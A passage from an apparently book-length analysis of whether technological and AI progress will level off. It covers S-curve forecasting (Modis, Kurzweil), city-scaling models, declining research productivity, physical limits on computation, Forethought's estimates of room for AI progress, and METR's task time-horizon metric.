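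Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a business forecaster, favoured the third kind. Modis (2012) argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a large S-curve contains smaller ones, which are small and brief at first, largest and longest around the middle, and small and brief again near the ceiling. In his example, a labourer on a computer maker's loading dock notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and could infer from this that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

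Kurzweil treated shorter cycles as a sign of acceleration, so the two men drew opposite conclusions from the same observation. To decide between them, the labourer would also need to know whether each new model was as big an improvement as the last.

Modis tried the method on Microsoft Windows. Each of the two versions after Windows XP had lasted little more than half as long as XP, and he concluded that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted. Windows 10 then lasted six years, longer than XP had. Some of his other ceilings were also too low. He expected internet use to level off at 72% of the population in America, not much above 67% in the European Union and, for the time being, 33% elsewhere. By the early 2020s, about 90% of people in America and the European Union were online, as were more than half of people elsewhere. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise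 less than eightfold from its level in about 2012, when Intel's largest processor had 3.1 billion. In 2022 Apple sold a processor with 114 billion, although it was two chips joined together.

He forecast AIDS deaths in the United States more accurately. A curve he had fitted to data up to 1988 put the ceiling at 2.3% of all deaths, close to the level reached in the mid-1990s, before better drugs brought the number down. The number of possible victims limits an epidemic, whereas chip makers can get past a limit by changing the design.

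### Twenty-eight milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

In 2002, Modis proposed a way to measure change as a whole. He collected lists of turning points from thirteen sources, one of them by the Nobel prize-winning chemist Paul Boyer, and grouped events that fell close together into 28 clusters, which he called milestones. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains how he turned their dates into a measure of complexity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Because he had chosen only events of the highest importance, he treated them all as equally important. The complexity each one adds is then 1 divided by the number of years until the next.

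| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, the New World, scientific method | 1461 | 316 | 0.003 |
| Steam engine, American and French revolutions | 1777 | 123 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 1900 | 50 | 0.020 |
| DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, Sputnik | 1950 | 45 | 0.022 |
| The internet, the human genome | 1995 | not yet known | not yet known |

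Modis fitted a logistic curve and an exponential to these values, measuring time by milestone number instead of calendar year. Both fitted about equally well, except that the exponential was too high for the most recent value. On the logistic fit, the 28th milestone falls almost exactly at the curve's midpoint, so change is now near its fastest and will soon slow down. If so, the baby-boom generation will have lived through more change than any generation before or after it, and later generations will have less to adapt to.

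Kurzweil used the same milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence of acceleration. He could do so because the gaps between them shorten fairly steadily for nearly the whole list, and the two curves separate only at the end. The curves lead to very different predictions about what comes next.

| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
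| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

About twenty years after his 2002 study, Modis checked the forecasts and counted none of the five new milestones the exponential had implied by then. For 2033 he suggests a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human landing on Mars, and for 2078, teleportation or the creation of life. He adds that some scientists might prefer the two future milestones on Boyer's list, the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans.

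The exponential is in the number of milestones. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many would have occurred by about 2022. In calendar time, the rate of milestones therefore follows a hyperbola, like von Foerster's population curve, and rises faster than an exponential. The world plainly no longer follows that curve. Kurzweil, however, put the singularity at about 2045, so this is much stronger evidence against extending the milestones in this way than against his forecast.

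### How far the result depends on the choice of milestones

Modis drew the first 28 milestones from thirteen sources, but he decided on his own that nothing since 1995 belongs with them. A fair repeat of the test would need thirteen new lists. Their compilers might well include AI, which Modis expects to qualify by 2033. If they dated it to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the gap after the internet would be 27 years, about halfway between the 14 years predicted by the exponential and the 38 predicted by the logistic. The latest value would be higher than any before it, and the peak would be harder to see.

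Modis's results depend as much on how he groups milestones as on how he dates them. He puts nuclear energy and the structure of DNA in one cluster. The first reactor ran in 1942 and biologists described DNA's structure in 1953, so counting them as separate milestones would leave a gap of 11 years. By Modis's formula, the reactor would then have added four times as much complexity as any milestone in his table.

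He defends his result by correctly pointing out that the fit hardly changes if one drops the Big Bang or even everything before humans. Those milestones are so far apart that their values are almost zero, so the position of the peak depends on a handful of recent gaps.

The steady shortening of the gaps between milestones, which Kurzweil sees as acceleration, may be partly an effect of memory. Counted back from 2000, the list has two to four milestones for every tenfold step in time from the Big Bang to a century ago, but only one for each of the last two steps. People usually know the recent past in more detail, and anyone who recalls about three turning points for every tenfold step will see history speeding up towards the year in which they make the list. A historian doing this in 1900 would have seen it speeding up towards 1900. The shortage of recent milestones, which Modis sees as a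 slowdown, could also come from how people make lists, since it is hard to name three world-changing events of the past ten years before anyone knows their consequences.

Modis also uses physics to argue for his peak. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder rises throughout, but the pattern is simple at the start, intricate in the middle and simple again at the end. Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette measured this rise and fall in complexity in a simulated cup, and Modis expects the world's complexity to follow the same course. However, the cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. Even if the complexity of the whole universe must peak, the coffee example gives no reason to place that peak in the 1990s.

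### Cities that have to keep innovating

Geoffrey West, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, and his colleagues derived a chain of cycles from measurements of cities instead of a list of events. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes within the same country and found that many quantities follow the formula

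Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is a city's population, Y is the quantity, Y₀ is a constant and β is an exponent. β is below 1 for infrastructure, such as petrol stations (0.77) and road surface (0.83), so large cities need less of it per person. It is about 1 for housing and jobs, and above 1 for wages (1.12), serious crime (1.16) and new patents (1.27).

*Universities Scale Like Cities* gives about 1.15 as the typical exponent for a city's wealth and innovation. Since 2 to the power of 1.15 is about 2.22, a city with twice the population produces 122% more in total, or 11% more per person. People also walk about 6% faster with each doubling of a city's population. In animals, the pace of life slows with size, so an elephant's heart beats more slowly than a mouse's.

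Bettencourt and colleagues then asked how a city grows if it uses what it produces both to maintain its people and to add new ones. Let R be the resources needed to maintain one person for a year and E the resources needed to add one. Then

Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt)

Rearranging this and dividing by N gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/N)(dN/dt) = (Y₀/E)N^(β−1) − R/E

If β is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks as the city grows, until it equals the second and growth stops. The population follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling at (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−β)), a shape that fits the growth of animals well. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the proportional growth rate rises with the population, which grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date.

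To find that date, replace N with x = N^(1−β), which turns the equation into a simple linear one. When β is above 1, x falls as N rises, and N is infinite when x reaches zero. This happens after

T = E/((β−1)R) × ln(s/(s−1))

where s is the city's output divided by what it needs for maintenance at the start. Bettencourt and colleagues take E/R to be about 20 years, roughly the time a person needs to become productive. Suppose that β is 1.15 and that a city of one million produces 50% more than it needs for maintenance. It grows by 2.5% in the first year and would reach infinity after 146 years. With the same constants, larger cities have less time.

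| Population at the start | Surplus over maintenance | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 146 |
| 10 million | 112% | 85 |
| 100 million | 199% | 54 |

A city runs short of something before it gets that far. If a shortage pushes output below what the people need, the population shrinks. With an exponent above 1, output then falls faster than the population, so the shortage gets worse and the city collapses. In the model, this collapse comes from the same feedback that drove the growth, without the delays that cause the fall in World3.

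A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants and starting a new cycle. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How do we bridge the gap between growing cities and finite resources?* (2013), summarizing West's work, notes that people have so far used innovation to push back such limits. But Bettencourt and colleagues calculate that the time available is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). It shrinks by about 10% each time the population doubles, so successive innovations must come at shorter intervals.

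That conclusion needs one more assumption. If the constants stayed the same after an innovation, the city's population would still reach infinity on the original date, so an innovation helps only by changing them. The length of the next cycle then depends on the new constants as well as on the population. If each innovation also led people to expect a higher standard of living, the cost of maintaining and adding a person would rise. If that rise brought the surplus back to 50% each time, every cycle would last the same 146 years, however large the city became.

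There is little evidence that the cycles shorten. Bettencourt and colleagues found shorter and shorter bursts of accelerating growth in the history of New York, but that is one city, and its population has risen by only about a tenth since 1950. They also measured the exponents by comparing many cities at one time, whereas the growth equation describes one city over time. In 2018 Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy tracked traffic delays in 101 American cities over about three decades and found that individual cities did not follow the curve that fitted all of them together. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues found that most such measures in England and Wales rose roughly in line with population, which means an exponent of about 1, and with an exponent of 1 the growth equation produces no singularity.

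### Whether people can keep up with the cycles

West worries mainly about the people who have to live through these cycles. In *Scale* (2017), he compared them to runners on an accelerating treadmill who must also jump to a faster one more and more often. The Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages were thousands of years apart, while the internet followed the computer by only a few decades. Bettencourt and colleagues wrote that major innovations now come less than a lifetime apart, so adults have to change how they live and work several times.

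Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, turned this worry into a condition for collapse. A society needs some minimum time to innovate, which depends partly on how long people take to learn. Once the cycles become shorter than that, it misses one and falls back. They call this burnout and offer it as a reason why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. Alternatively, they suggest, a civilisation could notice where it is heading and deliberately level off, choosing stability over growth.

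The model's numbers make burnout look distant, at least if N means population. For a city of a million, Bettencourt and colleagues put the first cycle at about 50 years. If each doubling of the population shortens the cycle by 10%, it drops below 20 years, the time it takes to raise and train a person, only after nine doublings, when the city would have 512 million people. World population will probably not double again. If it rises from 8.3 billion to 10.3 billion, as the United Nations projected in 2024, the cycles would shorten by about 3%.

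Wong and Bartlett instead suggest that the internet may be turning the whole world into a single city, because the scaling depends on how many people interact. Going from a city of 10 million to a connected world of 8 billion would cut the cycle to a little over a third of its length. They add that communication between AI systems might raise the exponent, though they call this speculative. No one has measured an exponent for the whole world, and with only one world, there is no other case to compare.

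They also note that with an exponent below 2 the cycles add up to an unlimited time, so a civilisation that never missed one could last for ever. This holds if the population grows by the same number of people in each cycle. If the population doubles in each cycle and the first cycle lasts 50 years, infinitely many cycles add up to only about 500 years.

Bettencourt and colleagues thought their conclusions very likely applied to companies too, but West later found that they mostly don't. According to the Long Now Foundation (2017), he reported that new companies resemble cities, but that their profits and sales then fail to keep pace with their size, and they eventually taper off and die as animals do. Publicly traded companies last about ten years on average. Cities survive because new firms replace the old ones. This succession is a chain of S-curves much like Kurzweil's, and people who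 lose their jobs when a firm closes bear much of the burden of each change.

### More researchers for the same progress

Kurzweil and West both assume that the next innovation will arrive if people put enough effort into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, measured how much effort that takes. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. In the industries, products and firms they studied, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. In their best-known example, Moore's law, doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that applied the same method outside the United States and also found falling productivity.

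This contradicts the model Kurzweil used to explain acceleration. If N in his equation stands for research effort, an 18-fold rise should have made the growth rate 18 times as high, but chips kept doubling about every two years.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years. World population grows by less than 1% a year. Derek de Solla Price's argument about the limits to science's growth therefore applies to chips as well, since firms can't indefinitely increase the number of researchers so much faster than the population grows.

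"Productivity" here means the percentage improvement per researcher. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold, so each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors a year as one in 1971. Ideas for doubling a chip's density have become harder to find, even though it is now far easier to find ideas for adding a million transistors. Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether exponential growth will last, and the percentage is the right measure for predicting that.

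### Whether machines could do the research

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses these findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are thousands of times more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the rest take longer and longer. A billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad accepts that AI might improve very quickly for a while, but he argues against sustained acceleration because even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

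He also rejects an argument by Nick Bostrom, who supposed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If so, each further unit of improvement gets easier as machines get better, and machines that did their own research would improve hyperbolically. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

Machines could supply the extra effort, because a laboratory that can't train 18 times as many engineers in a year could still copy a program 18 times. Thorstad concedes that machines would cope better than people with one cause of falling productivity, the growing amount that a researcher has to know. But he insists that the main cause is that easy discoveries run out, which would happen even with better researchers. He also notes that some defenders of rapid growth already include falling productivity in their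 models.

Settling the dispute requires knowing how fast research effort grows as well as how fast its productivity falls. Effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If machines did all the research and their number doubled whenever chips became twice as powerful, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and progress would accelerate despite the decline in productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. Robin Hanson had asked in 1998 how much harder further improvement becomes after each 1% gain. If difficulty rises by 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth is explosive. For chips, difficulty rises by about 0.2%.

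But chips are an unusually favourable case. For the American economy as a whole, similar estimates put the figure at around 3%. At that level, growth would be slower than linear even if machines did all the research. Estimates for AI research came later, with models of AI improving AI.

In a second argument, Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential growth in computing power led only to roughly linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The abilities of machine researchers might grow the same way. Suppose that each doubling of chip power adds as much research ability as the machines had at the start, while research becomes 14% harder. Progress would speed up to about three times its original pace after six or seven doublings and then slow down. It would return to its original pace only after 24 doublings,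 when chips would be nearly 17 million times as powerful as at the start, and it would keep slowing from there.

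## How high the laws of physics allow the plateau to be

Physicists have not calculated an upper limit for technology as a whole, but they have calculated several for computing, which most forecasts of a singularity depend on. Sandberg relied on limits of this kind in 1997 when he told the Extropians that the laws of physics set a very high ceiling.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat when it destroys information. The minimum for each bit is

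E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters have since confirmed the principle, according to *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026), and today's processors use far more energy than this.

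The mathematician John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical step uses this much energy. Landauer found that only irreversible steps do. A NOT operation swaps 0 and 1, so anyone who knows the output also knows the input. An AND operation gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs, and the machine has lost information. Seth Lloyd's 2000 *Nature* paper, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why this loss produces heat. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information can't disappear. It can move to another part of the computer's memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

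Landauer's limit therefore applies only to machines that erase information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. In principle such a machine draws energy from a battery for each step and returns it afterwards. Engineers have built partly reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. But real machines make errors and have to erase them, so some heat is unavoidable.

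The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at room temperature would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, give several estimates of how much computation the brain does, depending on what counts as an operation.

| One operation | Brain's operations per second | Erasures that 20 watts could pay for, per operation |
|---|---|---|
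| A signalling molecule acting at a synapse | 10¹⁹ | 700 |
| A neuron or synapse firing | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ | 7,000 to 7 million |
| A step in the information carried by nerve pulses | a few times 10¹² | about 2 billion |

The brain is well below the limit by every count, but the counts differ by a factor of millions, and neuroscientists don't know which one matters for thinking. The chemistry inside cells comes much closer to the limit. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that a cell uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to make or break a chemical bond, about 6 to 60 times Landauer's minimum. The comparison is loose, since breaking a bond isn't the same as erasing a bit, but it suggests that large gains over today's chips don't require exotic physics.

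### The most that a kilogram can compute

In 1962, Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, used quantum theory and E = mc² to work out how fast matter could compute if power and cooling were no obstacle. He concluded that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. At that rate, a computer as heavy as the Earth could process somewhat less than 10⁹³ bits in ten billion years. It couldn't try every setting of a panel of 310 on-off switches in that time, because there are about 2 × 10⁹³ of them. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so doubling the computer's mass would let it handle only one more switch.

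Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the quantum uncertainty relation. On the correct reading, energy limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds for such a change, where h is Planck's constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations a second. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so

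4 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

This is less than three times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more components doesn't raise it, because each component then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Lloyd called this one-kilogram, one-litre machine the "ultimate laptop", and nobody expects to build one. To reach full speed, it would have to convert its whole mass into energy, so Science News' *Going to digital extremes* called this its "first and only run". Its memory would be radiation at about 600 million degrees, with the energy of a 21-megaton bomb, and no known material could contain it. Errors are an equally serious problem, because even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the machine would have to shed 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's output.

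Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would need about 170 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Reading even a hundredth of its bits through a single channel at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

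### How much room AI has left

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applied limits like these to AI systems in a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The note measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it.

| Source of improvement | Room left |
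|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹² times |
| More efficient chips | about 10⁶ times |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 10⁵ times |
| More chips, with all of the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹ times |

Multiplied together, these give 10²³ without leaving the Earth and 10³² with all the Sun's energy.

The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. It then multiplied this ratio by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ because the brain is far from an ideal learner. For example, people spend little of their lives studying, and evolution had to fit the brain to the body. The total range is 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle.

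A lifetime total of 10²⁴ operations works out to about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years, which is the lowest of Lloyd and Reilly's estimates for neurons and synapses firing. Their highest estimate, 10¹⁸ a second, would cut the brain's lead over GPT-6 from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of 100, leaving a thousand times less room for better software.

For chips, Forethought started from today's efficiency of about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. It cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that present chip designs could become 200 times more efficient. It also assumed that an operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, in which case Landauer's limit allows a three-million-fold improvement. That assumption is generous, because an ordinary circuit for multiplying two such numbers contains hundreds of irreversible logic gates. Unless designers made the intermediate steps reversible,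 the maximum improvement would be closer to 100,000-fold.

The next table shows how long it would take to reach the limits if performance doubled every two years. It starts from a one-kilogram processor that uses a kilowatt of power and performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. Lloyd's operations are simpler than Forethought's, but on this scale the difference hardly matters.

| Limit | Operations per second | Years to reach it |
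|---|---|---|
| Present chip designs | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 15 |
| Landauer's limit, at one kilowatt | 3 × 10²² | 43 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 160 |
| Whole mass converted to energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 230 |

The highest ceiling is more than 10³² times the lowest, but at this pace computing power would reach it only about two centuries later. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), the philosopher Magnus Vinding cites Lloyd's similar estimate of 250 years, starting from the computers of 2000. He also cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who calculated that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at the pace of Moore's law for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light.

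None of these limits applies directly to intelligence. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses bounds like Landauer's and Bremermann's to cap the growth of a self-improving AI system, but the cap also depends on the largest gain in capability the system can get from each bit it processes. Nobody has measured that number, and it may change as systems improve.

### Technological maturity and growth per atom

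In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Nick Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that give a civilisation close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. A civilisation that gave up research today would plateau without being technologically mature. A mature civilisation could still leave many of its capabilities unused. Bostrom had earlier conjectured that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. He noted that this would be false if some possible technology were too hard to develop with any amount of effort.

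Robin Hanson reached a similar idea through economics. He predicted that people would eventually learn "everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms" (quoted in Econlib, 2009). After that, the economy could grow only by acquiring more atoms, and the speed of light limits how fast anyone can do so.

To show how soon physical limits would matter, Hanson supposed that the world economy kept doubling every 15 years. In ten thousand years it would double 667 times, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, and in 2009 the Earth had somewhat fewer than 10¹⁰ people. Each atom in the galaxy would therefore have to support, on average, the output of about 10¹⁴⁰ people at the 2009 standard of living.

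| Years | Doublings | Growth | Atoms per person's worth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 10³ | 10⁵⁷, as many as in the solar system |
| 1,600 | 107 | 10³² | 10²⁸, roughly as many as in a human body |
| 3,000 | 200 | 10⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 10,000 | 667 | 10²⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴⁰ |

Karnofsky makes a version of this argument with slower growth and calculates several world economies per atom. Long before the later dates, fewer atoms would be available than the table suggests, because travellers who left now could reach only a small part of the galaxy within 3,000 years.

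The economist Bryan Caplan objected in another Econlib (2009) post that value need not depend on atoms. He imagined a universe with one person and a virtual reality machine that makes that person's thoughts come true, and asked why that person's standard of living wouldn't be infinitely higher than ours. Hanson answered by imagining a gamble offered to someone who lives at bare subsistence and is moderately averse to risk. If a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times higher were possible, this person should give up a sure twentyfold rise in income for a chance to win that standard by rolling 69 ten-sided dice and getting a 1 on every die. Hardly anyone would accept that bet, so it is doubtful that any experience could be worth so much to a human.

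Hanson later allowed that other minds might value things differently. According to Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he wrote in *The Age of Em* that growth by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ over a million years seems impossible, "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies". Such growth would require only one doubling a century, much slower than the economy grows now.

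A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested counting particles of light instead of atoms, and estimated that the Sun's matter, converted into light, could store 10⁹⁷ bits. That is 10⁴⁰ times the number of atoms in the solar system, but at one doubling every 15 years it would extend growth by only about 2,000 years. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, concedes that none of this is a mathematical proof. He expects that if people learned how to arrange matter to get the most of what they value, they would approach the limit quickly, not by growing 2% a year for thousands of years.

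Hanson himself thinks much faster growth is possible. He has suggested, based on the pattern of past economic revolutions, that the world economy might one day double every week or two. At one doubling every 15 days, 200 doublings would take about eight years, and even light could reach only the nearest few stars in that time. Growth that fast would have to slow within a few years, so even a very high ceiling would give people hardly any extra time to adapt.

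### The case that useful ceilings are near

Vinding argues that many important technologies have little room left to improve. He quotes the physicist Tom Murphy, who points out that electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric plants and power lines are often about 90% efficient. A perfect motor would do only 11% more work than a 90% efficient one with the same electricity. Messages already travel at close to the speed of light, and a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. The economist Robert Gordon has argued that many of the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 brought gains that can happen only once.

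Vinding's conclusion about growth depends on how technologies work together. A factory needs motors, materials and transport as well as computers, so the parts that can no longer improve limit how much the whole can improve. If those parts account for a fifth of all costs, making everything else free would make output only five times as cheap. He also notes that growth in the world economy slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, even though computers became vastly better over the same period. He regards each such trend as weak evidence by itself. Slower population growth, which has little to do with technical limits, accounts for nearly half of this slowdown.

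A device can also become more useful after its efficiency has levelled off. A 90%-efficient motor in a washing machine saves hours of scrubbing, and engineers can put the same kind of motor in a drone or a robot. Efficiency limits how much work people get from each unit of energy, but not how many uses they find for that work. Vinding's examples are good evidence that easy gains in efficiency are running out in old industries, but much weaker evidence that technology as a whole is near its ceiling.

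Another possible limit comes from chaos. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that small uncertainties grow until more computation no longer improves a forecast. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by two days. Making the measurements a thousand times as precise extends it by 20 days, and a million times as precise by 40. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so the gains are even smaller. If most important decisions depended on forecasts like this, intelligence far beyond the human level would be of little use.

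Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are near them. In a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, the best volunteers predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as the others predicted events 100 days ahead. If errors in politics grew as they do in the weather example, predicting three times as far ahead would require cubing the precision of the starting information, say from one part in a thousand to one part in a billion. The best volunteers can't have known the state of the world that much more precisely, so the others were probably making poor use of information they already had.

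Sotala also cites evidence that people can follow only about three causes through six steps when they picture how a situation will develop, while computer models can track thousands of variables. Better predictions can help even when they are incomplete. A chess player can win by responding better at each move, without knowing the whole game in advance. Some tasks don't need a forecast at all. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees next month without a weather forecast. Sotala therefore concludes that chaos hardly limits what AI could do in practice, although it does rule out a mind that plans for every possibility.

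### Computation, comprehension and the limits that come first

A very high ceiling on computing doesn't by itself put the plateau beyond human understanding. For problems like Bremermann's switches, in which the number of possibilities doubles with each added part, a computer a million times as powerful can handle only about 20 more parts. Chaos limits forecasts in a similar way. In both cases, enormously more computing power brings a modest improvement that people could easily describe. Other problems benefit much more, and whether people could follow the results depends on the problem and on how well someone can explain the answer.

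Even if the laws of physics kept the plateau low, people might not understand the technology on it. The brain works far below all of these limits, but nobody can yet explain in detail how it produces a thought.

Practical limits will probably stop hardware progress long before Landauer's limit does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on that scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that chip progress has stalled or is approaching fundamental limits, depending on the measure. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes a 100,000-fold gap in efficiency to the design of digital machines rather than to physics, so closing it may require a new kind of computer.

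Heat could become a limit within decades. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the main obstacle for AI will be the Earth's capacity to absorb heat, ahead of data or money. Forethought estimates that AI chips used at most 0.3% of the world's electricity, or about 10 gigawatts. If their power use doubled every year, after 24 years it would equal the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. People would have to stop this growth well before then or move the computers into space.

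Even Forethought's limit for energy captured on Earth assumes 3,000 times today's supply, which is more than a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Few people would accept that many solar panels. Forethought deliberately left such human constraints out of its estimates, and warned that regulation and diminishing returns could slow progress much earlier. But better software can run without more power or new chips, and it accounts for 12 of the 23 factors of ten that Forethought estimated were possible without leaving Earth.

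## Forecasts of a plateau tested on AI, 2021 to 2026

The laws of physics allow so much further growth that they don't help predict when AI will plateau. Forecasters have therefore looked for signs of a slowdown in data on past progress. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, warned that this rarely works until growth has passed its inflection point.

Sandberg and colleagues started with forecasts they chose because they had failed. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 in the world. American output did peak in 1970 (and passed that peak decades later), but forecasters went on announcing an imminent world peak while world output kept rising. In July 2020 a team that had fitted a logistic model to COVID-19 cases predicted a peak that October and about 14 million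 infections in all. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Other forecasts have succeeded, such as Modis's forecast of AIDS deaths, but the failed ones tended to err in the same direction, placing the bend in the curve too close to the date of the forecast.

The same thing happened when the researchers simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as cases came in. Until the real inflection arrived, the fits kept placing it near the present, and their estimates of the final number of cases were unstable. In another simulation, two epidemics with different immunity levels and incubation periods followed the same curve for 18 days and then separated widely, like the matched curves in Armstrong's essay.

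Sandberg and colleagues also tested how much a forecaster could learn from five noisy readings taken before the inflection of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 if the forecaster already knew the growth rate. The closeness of these averages to 1 overstates how much the readings helped, because the researchers had assumed in advance that the ceiling was equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2, so a forecaster with no readings would have averaged 1.

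If a logistic fit places the inflection point at the present, its ceiling is twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating such a ceiling as a lower limit on the real one, unless there is reason to think that whatever slows growth acts strongly from early on.

### METR's time horizon

The AI data that forecasters argue about most come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock. AI systems attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits this curve to each system's results:

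p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. This curve is also a sigmoid, but its shape is unrelated to whether the horizon levels off over the years.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most real work, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean a system can do any task that takes an employee two hours.

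METR found that the horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike a percentage score, a horizon can keep growing as long as the testers can supply longer tasks. METR considered but rejected a logistic trend because it saw no sign of growth slowing and because the ceiling would have depended on small differences in the data.

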